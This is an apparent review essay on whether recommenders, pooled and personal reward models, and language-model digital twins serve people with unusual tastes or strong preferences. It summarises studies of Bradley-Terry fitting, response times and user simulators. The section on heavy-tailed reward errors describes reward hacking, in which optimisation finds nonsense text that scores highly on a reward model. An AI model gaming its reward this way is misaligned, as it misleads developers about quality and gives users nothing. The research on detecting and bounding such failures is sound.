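A language model can describe a person's taste in words, which might avoid the need for similar users. *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation* (Sguerra, Epure and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 64 employees of the music service Deezer. Three language models wrote short profiles of each person based on 15 selected tracks, using listening histories of four different lengths. Participants rated their own 12 profiles and five profiles of other people from 1 to 7.

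Participants preferred their own profiles to other people's, but they rated profiles with more rap lower and those with more metal higher, even after adjustments for age, long-term taste and how narrow a person's taste was. People with narrow tastes gave higher ratings than those with broad tastes, probably because 15 tracks can represent a narrow taste more fully.

Sguerra and colleagues measured how much higher people rated their own profiles than other people's. Liking popular tracks made no clear difference to this gap. That does not show that the profiles were equally accurate for mainstream and unusual listeners, because a mainstream listener is likely to find other people's profiles fairly accurate too, which shrinks the gap. When the researchers used the profiles to recommend tracks, people who liked popular music got better recommendations. Ratings and recommendation accuracy were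 only weakly related, so a profile that a person recognises does not necessarily predict their choices.

One participant found two genres missing from their profile, carioca funk and Afrobeat, which they loved but seldom streamed because they did not know how to find good tracks. The profiles used the most-played tracks of the most-played artists, so they could not show a strong preference that seldom led to a play. A more capable language model given the same 15 tracks would have the same problem, but asking the listener one question could solve it.

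Newer recommenders have improved accuracy, though not always for the groups considered here. *OneChord* (Li, Pan and Qi, 2026) combines two scores for each item, one from the item's code and one from its similarity to the user's history. The paper compares this method with the best earlier system on six Amazon data sets.

| History length | Earlier system, NDCG@5 | OneChord, NDCG@5 | Average gain |
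|---|---|---|---|
| At most 5 items | 0.0394 | 0.0419 | 6.6% |
| 6 to 10 items | 0.0356 | 0.0389 | 9.1% |
| 11 to 20 items | 0.0334 | 0.0377 | 12.8% |

People with long histories gained the most but still had the lowest scores, so more records do not guarantee better recommendations. This may be because people who buy more also buy a wider range of things. The gain was 3.6% when the correct answer was a tail item and 8.0% when it was a popular one, so the system still favours popular items, as other generative recommenders do. Neither comparison shows whether unusual users gained.

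Research on recommenders that use language models has mostly examined social groups rather than users with unusual tastes. In *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, more than half of the listed studies on fairness to users concern social attributes such as gender, age or nationality. A recommender could serve men and women equally well and still serve people with unusual tastes poorly.

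### How much of the gap is irreducible?

The repairs show that at least part of the gap can be closed. On MovieLens-1M, the mixture of experts closed about 18% of the gap between the standard model's scores for the least typical and most typical fifths of users. This raised the least typical fifth only to the level that the next fifth had before the repair. The remaining difference may reflect less predictable choices, shorter histories or weaknesses that a better model could remove.

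One of the four methods in the Last.fm study predicts play counts from each listener's average and each track's average, without learning which listeners have similar tastes. Its error was 63.5 for unusual listeners and 61.3 for mainstream ones, a gap about three-quarters as large as the one under matrix factorisation. Most of the gap therefore exists even without learning from similar listeners. Learning from them helped unusual listeners nearly as much as mainstream ones, reducing the error by 9.0% and 10.5% respectively.

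Some of that three-quarters of the gap may still be reducible, because averages for obscure tracks rest on fewer listeners and more data could improve them. The scale also makes small errors easier for some listeners than for others. If someone plays one track 500 times and every other track once or twice, nearly all their scores are between 1 and 3 out of 1,000, so errors tend to be small. Someone who spreads their plays more evenly has scores across the whole range. Some of the gap may therefore reflect listening habits rather than rare tastes.

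Extra information about a person can also show that an error was reducible. Li, Urbano and Hanjalic found that a recommender that also read users' reviews predicted ratings better than matrix factorisation, with the largest gains for people whose ratings matrix factorisation had predicted worst. These gains were larger than retraining alone would produce. However, the matrix-factorisation model used settings tuned for the other recommender, so the benefit of reviews is probably smaller than the measured difference.

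They then added a second training goal of preserving enough information about each user to reconstruct their reviews. On three data sets, this reduced the typical error for the middle 80% of users by 0.006 to 0.027 rating points. For the worst-served 10%, the error rose by 0.012 to 0.031 points. Retraining alone would normally lower the measured error for the worst-served users, so the harm is probably real. The researchers had chosen the strength of the new goal by its average benefit across users, and the gains for the 80% outweighed the losses for the 10%.

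Li, Urbano and Hanjalic accept this loss because they consider the worst-served users "hard to satisfy anyway", but their results do not establish that these users are hard to satisfy. Without repeated ratings from the same people, high errors could reflect inconsistent answers or stable tastes that the model has not learned.

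## Can reward models recover unusual raters and strong preferences?

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, which show which of two responses a rater prefers but give very little information about how strongly. Most reward models also pool everyone's comparisons, so they score a response the same way for a rater with unusual tastes as for everyone else.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater prefers response x to response y with probability σ(r(x) - r(y)), where r is the reward and σ(g) = 1/(1 + e^(-g)). Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Fitting the model means finding the rewards that make the observed choices most likely, which are the rewards that maximise the sum of log σ(r(chosen) - r(rejected)) over all comparisons.

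*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a reward model for language models in which a neural network turns each prompt and response into a long list of numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of those numbers. If the network stays fixed, fitting the weights is a logistic regression on the difference between the lists for the two responses being compared. The fit therefore determines only differences in reward, not absolute levels.

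### Why choices reveal little about strength

A rater picks the better response 95.3% of the time if the reward gap is 3, and 99.75% of the time if it is 6. The probability of picking the better response 20 times out of 20 is 38% for a gap of 3 and 95% for a gap of 6, so this result is only about 2.5 times as likely under the larger gap. Even an infinite gap would make it only 2.6 times as likely as a gap of 3 does. The difference shows up in the rare times the rater picks the worse response, about one choice in 21 for a gap of 3 and one in 404 for a gap of 6.

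When the choices are unanimous, the likelihood keeps rising as the gap grows, so no finite gap fits best. Developers normally add a penalty on large rewards or weights, a form of shrinkage, and the fitted gap then depends on the strength of the penalty. If the penalty is equivalent to a normal prior centred on zero, 20 unanimous choices give a fitted gap of 2.1 when the prior variance is 1, 3.9 when it is 10 and 5.8 when it is 100. In a real reward model, comparisons on other prompts also affect the gap, because all prompts share the same parameters.

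Preference strength is also hard to compare between people. A rater's probability of choosing x over y may be σ(β(r(x) - r(y))), where β measures how consistently the rater acts on a difference in reward. The choices determine only the product of β and that difference, so a rater who has strong preferences but chooses inconsistently can look the same as one who has weak preferences but chooses consistently.

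### What one pooled reward learns when raters differ

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) describes a case in which a majority outvotes a minority with a much stronger preference. For example, suppose 70% of raters slightly prefer a recipe with nuts, by a gap of 1, while 30% have an allergy and prefer the version without nuts by a gap of M. The table shows what a single Bradley-Terry reward learns.

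| Strength of the minority's preference, M | Choices for the recipe with nuts | Pooled reward gap in its favour | Average utility gap in its favour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59.2% | 0.37 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 52.6% | 0.10 | -0.2 |
| 10 | 51.2% | 0.05 | -2.3 |
| 100 | 51.2% | 0.05 | -29.3 |

The pooled reward favours nuts no matter how strong the allergy is. Once the allergic minority almost always picks the same recipe, a stronger preference cannot change its choices any further.

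With more than two responses, the pooled reward ranks them like a Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each option a voter ranks below it. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, attribute this result to Siththaranjan and colleagues. If raters compare all pairs equally often and each response has its own reward, the best-fitting model predicts each response's average win rate to be the same as the observed one. A response with a higher reward has a higher predicted win rate, so the rewards rank responses by their observed average win rates.

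For example, suppose 60% of raters rank three responses in the order A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A wins 60% of its comparisons and B wins 70%, so the pooled reward puts B first, even though most raters prefer A to B. If raters never saw C, A would come first. The pooled ranking happens to favour the minority here, but it doesn't measure how strong anyone's preferences are.

Aouad and colleagues also derive how much each rater counts when rewards are weighted sums of features and the feature differences are normally distributed. The pooled weights are then proportional to an average of the raters' own weights, in which each rater counts in proportion to the variance of their choices. Raters with strong preferences choose predictably, so their weights count for less in the average. Their formula implies that these raters still have influence, because a rater's contribution is this variance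 multiplied by the strength of the preference, and the product levels off above zero as strength grows. Aouad and colleagues conclude instead that the fit ignores such raters in the limit. If one rater's typical reward gap is about 1, a rater with preferences ten times as strong has about 1.9 times the influence, and even stronger preferences would never bring that to 2. The pooled fit therefore limits the influence of strong preferences, much as Huber's estimator limits the influence of large values.

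*MiCRo* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proves that if raters belong to subgroups with different preferences, a single Bradley-Terry model always has a higher loss than a model given each rater's subgroup, however much data it is trained on. But the paper's lower bound on the extra loss shrinks as the smallest subgroup's share of the comparisons falls. If one of two subgroups supplies 0.1% of the comparisons, the bound is at most 0.001, so predicting that subgroup's preferences badly may barely raise the average loss.

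### Changing what the pooled reward aims at

Aouad and colleagues' sign estimator considers only whether the fitted reward ranks two responses as the rater did, whereas the usual loss also depends on the difference between their rewards. The estimator therefore learns the majority's choice on each pair. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority prefers the response with the higher average utility, and the estimator recovers the right ranking. In the nut example, utilities are not symmetric, so the sign estimator still recommends nuts.

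Aouad and colleagues tested it without assuming symmetry, using digital twins, which are simulated people calibrated to real users. Disagreement with the population's average preferences fell from 12% to 8%. The angle between the learned and true average weights fell from 63° to 41°, so the learned weights still pointed well away from the true ones.

Echenique and colleagues record how long each choice takes to get more information about preference strength. They use the drift-diffusion model from psychology, in which evidence accumulates with random noise at an average rate v, equal to the difference in utility. The rater chooses when the total reaches b or -b. The choices follow a Bradley-Terry model with a gap of 2bv, and stronger preferences produce faster answers. If b is 1, the average time is 0.60 units for a gap of 3 and 0.33 for a gap of 6. Over 20 choices, the standard errors of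 these averages are about 0.10 and 0.04, so response times separate two strengths that the choices alone barely distinguish.

Their estimator gives more weight to faster choices, and its estimate of average utility is unbiased if b is known. It would reject the recipe with nuts once M exceeded about 2.3. When b is unknown, they estimate it from the same response times. On real choices between smaller, earlier payments and larger, later ones, estimating b worked as well as knowing it, while a method that used only the choices stayed biased.

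Choices between chatbot responses are harder to time because raters spend much of the delay reading. The main method also assumes that b is the same for everyone, so a cautious rater looks like one with weak preferences. A bored rater or a script that clicks immediately would look like someone with an extreme preference. If b is 1, an answer after 0.6 units of time gets a weight of about 0.7, while an answer after 0.05 units gets about 19.

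*MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) lets β vary instead. It extends direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. The new method averages each predicted probability over a learned distribution of β. The paper reports a gain of 11.2 points in aggregate performance for a small model, Pythia-2.8B. But the distribution is the same for every comparison, so it describes how much preference strength varies without identifying whose preference is strong.

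MixDPO can reduce the influence of rare raters. Under ordinary DPO, a comparison that the model strongly contradicts has an almost constant influence on the model, however large the contradiction. One version of MixDPO starts with a gamma distribution of β, and under that distribution the influence weakens as the contradiction grows. At a gap of 100 in log-probability, it is about a sixth as strong as under DPO. Preferences that few others share are especially likely to contradict the model this strongly.

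These methods have different objectives, so they can recommend different recipes from the same raters. The table also includes max-min training, which favours the worst-served group.

| Method | Objective | Recipe when M is large |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pooled reward | Match how often responses win | With nuts |
| Sign estimator | Match the majority on each pair | With nuts |
| Response times | Maximise average utility | Without nuts |
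| MixDPO | Fit choices whose consistency varies | With nuts |
| Max-min training | Help the worst-served group | Without nuts |

Maximizing average utility protects a large minority with strong preferences, but one person in 10,000 would need to prefer an option about 10,000 times as strongly as everyone else prefers the alternative to outweigh them. A chatbot that knew who was asking could include nuts for people who like them and leave them out for people with an allergy, so nobody would have to lose.

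### Personal reward models

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give each person their own reward function but build all of them from shared parts. A neural network computes d features of each response, and person h's reward is

w1φ1 + w2φ2 + … + wdφd,

where the features φ are the same for everyone and the weights w belong to h. This resembles matrix factorisation, except that the features come from the text of the response, so the model can score responses nobody has rated. The method has two stages:

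1. Train the features and the raters' weights together, using comparisons labelled with an anonymous rater number.
2. For a new person, keep the features fixed and fit only the d weights to that person's comparisons, by logistic regression.

They also prove a bound on the gap between training loss and true loss, for m raters with n comparisons each. The variance term in this bound is

(average variance within raters / n + variance between raters) / m.

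Collecting more comparisons per rater reduces only the first part of the bound, so for a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is tightest when each one comes from a different rater. However, the bound applies to the average loss, and a single comparison gives almost no information about one rater's weights.

For their main experiment, Barreto and colleagues created artificial raters to judge 60,829 pairs of responses from a public data set. They defined 13 measurable features, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs. Each rater liked or disliked each feature, which allows 8,192 different raters. They gave the model only the raters' choices, so it had to learn its own features, and then tested it on 500 new raters.

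With ten comparisons from each new rater, a version with 32 features predicted about 70% of that rater's other choices correctly. Fitting personal weights to the features of an ordinary pooled reward model did no better than the pooled model, so the features have to come from training that distinguishes between raters. Two language models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, performed at chance when given the ten comparisons in their prompts, but current models are much stronger and might do better.

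Low-rank reward modelling uses the same structure. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, describes a version called LoRe, which learns a small set of basis reward functions and represents each person as a weighted combination of them. She cites evidence that ten comparisons can be enough to fit a new person's weights. In LoRe the weights cannot be negative and must add up to one. A person's reward gap between two responses therefore cannot exceed the largest gap between those responses in any basis function, so LoRe cannot represent stronger preferences. Freedman drops this restriction on the weights in her experiments so that the model can represent people who dislike what others like.

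In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) predict a new person's preferences by including that person's comparisons in the input to a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, instead of fitting weights. They prove that if the network is given only choices, its predictions stay wrong for some people even after unlimited comparisons. The network averages the feature differences between chosen and rejected responses, and this average hardly changes once a preference is strong. With one feature, the average is 0.46 for a reward gap of 1, 0.91 for a gap of 3 and 0.995 for a gap of 6. The network then applies a fixed linear conversion. If the conversion is correct for a gap of 1, it turns a gap of 6 into about 2.2, so the network predicts a 90% chance that the person chooses the preferred response instead of 99.75%.

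Sun and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limit of binary choices, but their proof covers only a single layer with a linear conversion. Logistic regression on the same unlimited number of choices would recover the weights, provided the features vary enough. With a realistic number of choices, strong preferences remain hard to measure, and Sun and colleagues again propose adding response times.

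### Raters outside the shared features

Like matrix factorisation, a personal reward model can represent unusual combinations of shared features, but not a taste that depends on something those features omit. If no feature reflects whether a recipe contains nuts, two recipes that differ only in nuts get the same score for everybody.

The loss of accuracy depends on how much of a person's reward the features capture. Suppose reward differences are normally distributed and a person always picks the response with the higher reward. If the shared features explain half the variance in the person's reward differences, no choice of weights can predict more than 75% of their choices. If the features explain a tenth, the limit is about 60%. An extreme preference for something the features omit lowers the limit the most, because it accounts for most of the variance.

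None of these studies tested individuals whose preferences were known to lie outside the learned features. Barreto and colleagues' 500 new raters had the same 13 likes and dislikes as the training raters, in different combinations. All the likes and dislikes were equally strong, so nobody had an extreme preference. Freedman simulated raters from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries whose values differed greatly, but they all judged responses by the same six moral concerns. The typical weight on authority, for example, was 1.2 for 16th-century traditionalists and -0.4 for 21st-century progressives. Sun and colleagues allow new people to have weights unlike any in training, but assume the features are known and shared.

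The closest test is a second experiment by Barreto and colleagues, which used eight or ten existing reward models as raters. They trained on all but one, then fitted the held-out rater with 50 comparisons. Their method matched or beat the pooled model in most cases. This test is more demanding than the first because the held-out rater was not built from a known list of features. However, each of these reward models reflects the average preferences of many people, so it is a poor stand-in for an unusual person.

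Two collections of real comparisons, PRISM and the five-country Community Alignment collection described earlier, allow a better test. According to Imai and colleagues, PRISM covers more than 1,500 people and includes information about their backgrounds and values, as well as conversations about controversial topics. A researcher could learn features from some of the people in these collections and check how well those features predict the others' choices. If the model's accuracy for a rater stayed low as it received more of their comparisons, that rater might have preferences the features don't capture.

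The main difficulty is that each person makes few comparisons. The median annotator in Community Alignment had 26 conversations. If each conversation supplied one comparison and half were used to fit the weights, 13 would remain for testing, and a measured accuracy of 70% would have a standard error of about 13 percentage points. Unless raters were asked some questions more than once, low accuracy could also mean that a rater was inconsistent. Researchers could therefore estimate how common unusual raters are more reliably than they could identify them.

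So far, Imai and colleagues have used both collections to compare demographic groups. They found that education groups with few annotators tended to have smaller preference margins, meaning that the model favoured their chosen responses less strongly. MixDPO raised the average margin across groups on PRISM. But a margin can grow without changing which response the model favours, and someone in a small education group may have ordinary preferences.

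### Optimising against a reward with heavy-tailed errors

Training a chatbot to get high scores from a reward model also favours responses whose scores are high by mistake. The usual safeguard is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the original chatbot. The divergence is the logarithm of how many times more likely each response has become, averaged over the new chatbot's responses.

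Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that heavy-tailed reward errors can defeat this penalty. Suppose a chatbot's responses score above t with probability t^(-1.5). If the chatbot is changed to give a response scoring above one million once in every 100,000 answers, and otherwise behaves as before, its average reward rises by at least 10, but its KL divergence from the original is only about 0.0001. If those high scores are errors, users gain nothing. If the probability were e^(-t) instead, raising the average by 10 would require a divergence of at least 7.6.

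The theorem shows that such chatbots exist, but it doesn't show that training will find one. Kwa and colleagues also prove that loosening the penalty can raise true utility without limit if errors and true utility are independent and light-tailed, and true utility has no upper bound. They note that a bounded reward prevents the failure. But a bound low enough to limit errors may also make a strong genuine preference look like a moderate one.

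They then examined two open reward models. The scores of 16,000 chatbot-written texts looked approximately normal, although results for random token strings were less clear for one of the models. A direct search for high-scoring strings found only modest gains. Using the best string 1% of the time would have raised the average reward by about 0.02 at a KL divergence of 13. This is evidence against heavy-tailed scores in ordinary use, but the errors in those scores can't be measured without knowing the true utilities.

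In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise report that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. They created heavy tails by raising the size of each score to the power of 6, 8 or 10 while keeping its sign. This preserves the order of responses and changes only the gaps between scores, which are hard to measure from choices. With a KL penalty, the training reward kept rising, while the score from a stronger reward model rose at first and then collapsed.

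A Rényi penalty, which increases more when a rare response becomes much more likely, gave steadier results. In the numerical example above, the order-2 version would be about 0.1 instead of 0.0001. But it does not work for every heavy tail. If the chatbot sought scores above a trillion and did so correspondingly less often, the average reward would still rise by at least 10, while the order-2 penalty would fall back to about 0.0001. Zhang and colleagues' guarantee covers tails that fall faster than any power law.

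Their last experiment trained a model to find token sequences that exploit a reward model. This kind of search can produce nonsense with very high scores. Under a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. A reward model that looks light-tailed on ordinary text may therefore have large errors on other text that optimisation can find.

Developers can also use a reward model without further training by generating N responses and picking the one it scores highest, a method called best-of-N. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, show that when true quality is bounded and the reward model's errors are independent of it, the result depends on the tails of those errors. With normal errors, the quality of the chosen response keeps improving as N grows. With errors whose tails fall exponentially, it levels off. With heavier tails, it eventually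 returns to that of a random response, because very high scores then come mostly from large errors rather than from better responses.

They tested 13 reward models on five tasks with checkable answers, using 32 responses per prompt. In six of the 65 model-task combinations, all involving writing code, responses in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. One model did best with N = 2 and lost 5.9 percentage points by N = 32. These failures do not establish heavy tails, because the test uses only the order of the scores. The other 59 results do not rule out heavy tails either, because a pool of 32 responses cannot reveal errors that appear once in thousands.

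*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows that choosing the highest-scoring response can fail even without heavy tails. This can happen with normally distributed scores if the scores of incorrect responses vary more than those of correct ones. Suppose correct responses score 1 point higher on average, with a standard deviation of 1. If the standard deviation for incorrect responses is 1.5, their highest score catches up with that of correct responses at roughly 7 responses. If it is 1.2, this takes about 270,000.

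*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) limits scores to between 0 and 1 and calls the tail heavy when many responses score near the top, so the term does not refer to rare, enormous scores here. The method selects more cautiously on such prompts, but its results are not evidence about power-law errors.

Personal reward models could have the problem Yano and colleagues describe. An error in a person's weight for a feature most affects the scores of responses with extreme values of that feature, so those scores vary more. Barreto and colleagues tested best-of-N with up to 40 responses per prompt, using personal weights fitted to 30 comparisons, on artificial raters whose tastes the features could express. The advantage over the pooled model grew with N, so errors in the weights did not cancel the benefit for these raters. If someone cares about something the features omit, a larger N would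 not help the model find responses that are better in that respect, and could favour worse ones.

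## Do language-model simulations of people reach the extremes?

A simulation produces people's answers and behaviour, unlike a reward model, which scores what they might like. Builders of digital twins and user simulators argue that these are already accurate enough to be useful. Critics reply that the accuracy comes mostly from answers that typical people give, so simulations cannot yet replace real people, least of all unusual ones.

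### The case for digital twins

Park and colleagues built the best-known twins from interviews. They had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 Americans for two hours each, then gave a language model each transcript and asked it to answer survey questions as that person. People do not always repeat their own answers, so the researchers divided each twin's accuracy by how accurately the person reproduced their own answers two weeks later. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports the result for a general opinion survey as 85%. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) cites later figures of 83% for interviews alone and 86% for interviews combined with survey answers. A model given only demographic facts reached 74%.

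Toubia and colleagues built twins from questionnaires instead. Their public data set, Twin-2K-500, covers 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic choices and other subjects. The twins were 72% accurate, which is 88% of the participants' own consistency.

Twins can also answer questions that the original survey didn't ask, and researchers can group them afterwards in any way they like. *Personalized Prediction of Perceived Message Effectiveness* (2026) reports that twins predicted how people would rate health messages better than either conventional supervised models or language models without a personal history. The twins' scores also covered a wider range.

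### The Columbia mega-study

Peng and colleagues, most at Columbia University, tested the Twin-2K-500 twins on new questions. They invited the original participants back for 19 studies, and 1,784 people took part. The studies measured 164 outcomes, such as willingness to share a news article. Each twin ran on GPT-4.1 and received its person's earlier answers, about 128,000 characters of text, followed by the same new questions.

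Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833. The correlation measures whether people who gave higher answers than other people have twins that gave higher answers than other twins.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
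|---|---|---|
| Full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| None, with random answers instead of a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Chance could easily explain the full record's improvement in accuracy over demographics. But the full record did improve the correlation, so the twins were somewhat better at ranking people than at predicting their exact answers.

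High relative accuracy is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. The Twin-2K-500 figures imply that participants reproduced their own earlier answers with about 82% accuracy. If they were equally consistent in the new studies, a model given no information about them would have a relative accuracy of about 90%. The improvement over a demographic model is more informative, and it was 9 to 12 points for Park and colleagues' twins.

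The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, they were closer to the answers of the model with no personal information (a distance of 0.175 of the scale) than to those of the real person (0.252). Accuracy was higher for political moderates, people who attend religious services moderately often, and people with more education or income. Twins that stay near the middle of a scale will be more accurate for anyone whose answers lie there, which may explain part of the advantage for moderates.

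Peng and colleagues got similar results with other language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The highest correlation in any configuration was 0.232, from GPT-4.1 with its randomness setting at zero.

They also asked how much anyone could predict from these records. They trained XGBoost, a standard method that combines many small decision trees, on the new answers of up to 650 participants and used it to predict the others' answers. The correlation between predicted and actual answers stayed below 0.29, which suggests that 500 survey answers contain limited information about how someone will answer unrelated questions. The twins did as well as an XGBoost model trained on about 180 people, which is impressive because they had seen none of the new answers.

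### Two readings of a narrow spread

Under-dispersion looks like an obvious fault, but whether it is one depends on what the twin is for. Let Y be a person's answer and X everything the model knows about them. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is m(X), the average answer among people with the same record. The variance of real answers then splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = Var(m(X)) + the average variance of Y among people with the same record.

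Unless the record determines the answer completely, the best predictions must vary less than the answers do. The covariance of m(X) and Y equals the variance of m(X), which gives an exact rule:

SD of the best predictions / SD of the answers = their correlation.

At a correlation of 0.2, the best predictions are only a fifth as spread out as people's real answers. This is shrinkage again, and a twin that made its answers more extreme would be less accurate on average.

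A simulator that has to reproduce a population should instead draw at random from the answers that people with the same record give. As in the earlier example of a group in which 70% answer yes, matching the group makes predictions for individuals less accurate. The draws vary as much as real people's answers, but their correlation with the real person's answer falls from r to r², and their squared error doubles. The table compares the two methods for normally distributed answers with a standard deviation of 1 and r = 0.2.

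| | Best point prediction | Random draw |
|---|---|---|
| Spread relative to real people | 0.2 | 1 |
| Correlation with the person's answer | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| Average squared error | 0.96 | 1.92 |
| Share of simulated answers more than 2 above average | almost none | 2.3% |
| The same share for people whose real answer is 3 above average | almost none | 3.0% |

Extreme answers are as common in the random draws as among real people, but they are mostly assigned to the wrong people. Someone who gave a very extreme answer is hardly more likely than anyone else to get an extreme simulated answer. Matching extreme answers to the right people would require more information about each person.

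### Tests that separate the two readings

One test is to fit a line that predicts people's answers from their twins' answers. Its slope is the correlation between the two times the ratio of the people's spread to the twins' spread. The slope is 1 for the best point predictions. If the correlation is 0.2 and the twins have half the human spread, the slope is 0.4. Those twins vary too little to serve as a simulated population and too much to be good predictions.

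Asking each twin the same question twice, with fresh randomness, tests the other use. If the twin draws correctly, the person's real answer is like one more draw from the same distribution. Across people, two simulated answers for the same person should then correlate with each other as strongly as either does with the real answer. If simulated answers correlate at 0.9 with each other but only 0.2 with real ones, most of the differences between twins don't reflect real differences between people.

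Adjusting the spread of simulated answers afterwards does not add information about individuals. In *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, Zhang and Ma (2026) reshaped twins' answers to a personality questionnaire to match the human distribution. This partly random procedure consistently lowered the correlation between twins and people on individual questions. Correcting only each question's average removed most of the difference in average trait scores and hardly affected the correlations.

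Zhang and Ma also found that, in every task, the twins tended to answer too low for people with high answers and too high for people with low ones. They interpret this as flattening individual differences. But even the best possible point predictions have this pattern. If r is the correlation between those predictions and the real answers, a line that predicts their error from the real answer has a slope of r² - 1, or -0.96 when r is 0.2. The pattern alone therefore shows a lack of information rather than a badly built twin.

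### Matching averages without identifying individuals

Twins can reproduce an experiment's result without showing who responded unusually. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, point out that shuffling the twins' answers among people would not change the overall distribution. They examined 12 classic experiments in Twin-2K-500, in which two groups of people saw different versions of a problem. They subtracted each group's average, then correlated what remained of the twins' answers with what remained of the people's.

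In one experiment, the wording of a choice shifted people's answers by 0.76 standard deviations and their twins' by 0.94, a fairly good match. The remaining correlation between people's answers and their twins' was 0.003. Across the 12 experiments, the median correlation was 0.028 and the highest was 0.260, in an experiment where the twins' average effect had the wrong sign.

These correlations limit how many real participants twins can replace. In prediction-powered inference, a researcher uses some real answers to correct the twins' average error, then adds twin answers for other people to reduce noise. Even with unlimited twins, this can lower the estimate's variance by at most a fraction r², where r is the correlation. For the experiment with the highest correlation, that is 6.7%, worth about 7% more participants. Making up for a 10% shortfall in participants requires a correlation of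 at least √0.1, or about 0.32. In Wang and colleagues' tests with 90% of the original participants, the twins did not make up the shortfall in any of the 12 experiments.

These twins ran on GPT-4.1-mini, and many of the problems have no obvious link to personality or background. Wang and colleagues therefore added a more favourable test, in which American Democrats and Republicans estimated how negatively the other party views them. The newer models had learned more about the parties than about which party members were unusual. GPT-5.4 roughly halved GPT-4.1-mini's error on the average results, from 44.8 to 23.3 points, but the correlation for individuals rose only from 0.190 to 0.222. Across six models, the largest possible reduction in variance was 6.9%.

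Zhang and Ma reached a similar result with six other models on Twin-2K-500. Accuracy was between 68% and 72%, but most correlations on individual questions were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks the correlations were within the range expected from random answers. Correlations across questions, calculated separately for each person, were much higher, but these can be high even if the model knows nothing about the person. If nearly everyone rates honesty above long queues, a generic model will rank those two items correctly for almost anyone. Peng and colleagues note that Park and colleagues' higher correlation was also calculated across questions.

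In one vaccination scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, but five of Zhang and Ma's models refused in only 0.2% to 9.4% of cases. Such a narrow spread is a serious fault in a simulation, because an organisation that relied on it would barely notice nearly half of the public.

### A stronger result from German survey data

Kinzinger and Hartmann offer the best recent evidence for the builders. They made twins of 500 participants in the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey. The fullest records contained the person's answers to 766 questions, and the twins were tested on 183 others. The best accuracy was 0.788, from the open model Gemma 4, and the best correlation was 0.590, from Qwen 3. On a question with that correlation, and with enough twins available, twins could replace about a third of the real answers by the formula above.

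The twins' spread was also close to that of real people, averaging 0.99 times the human spread for Qwen 3, 0.88 for Gemma 4 and 1.07 for Ministral 3. Since Qwen 3's correlation averaged 0.43, the slope test gives about 0.44. Someone whose twin's answer is one standard deviation above average is typically less than half a standard deviation above average themselves. Treating these twins' answers as predictions therefore overstates individual differences. To test whether the twins draw correctly from each person's range of answers, a researcher would need to ask them the same questions repeatedly.

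The main reason for caution is that the held-out questions came from the same survey as the records. Kinzinger and Hartmann divided the questions at random. About 22% of the held-out questions concerned migration and integration, and 16% concerned housing and household equipment. If a record shows that someone rents a small flat, several other housing answers become easy to guess. The mega-study asked about unrelated subjects months or years later. Kinzinger and Hartmann think the German survey contains more information that distinguishes people. Both explanations could be true, and asking the German participants and their twins questions on new subjects would show how much each contributes.

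### Simulated users of AI assistants

Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, compared 24 user simulators for AI assistants with real users. Their method works as follows:

1. Take 5,000 coding conversations and 5,000 writing conversations from WildChat, and extract the user's goal from each.
2. Give each goal to a simulator and let it talk to a fixed assistant.
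3. Have a language model describe how each real and simulated user behaved, including how they made requests, gave feedback and phrased messages.
4. Sort the descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour.
5. Compare the share of real and simulated users in each cluster, using the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the shares are identical.

| | Coding | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| Two sets of real users | 0.028 | 0.020 |
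| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.246 | 0.466 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.248 | 0.479 |
| UserLM-8b, trained to imitate users | 0.349 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.3, 70 billion parameters | 0.469 | 0.615 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | 0.423 | 0.608 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest divergence on coding, but that was still almost nine times the divergence between two sets of real users. On writing, UserLM-8b did best, although its training data overlapped with the test conversations. Only two of the model families improved consistently with size, and the smaller Llama model was closer to real users than the larger one.

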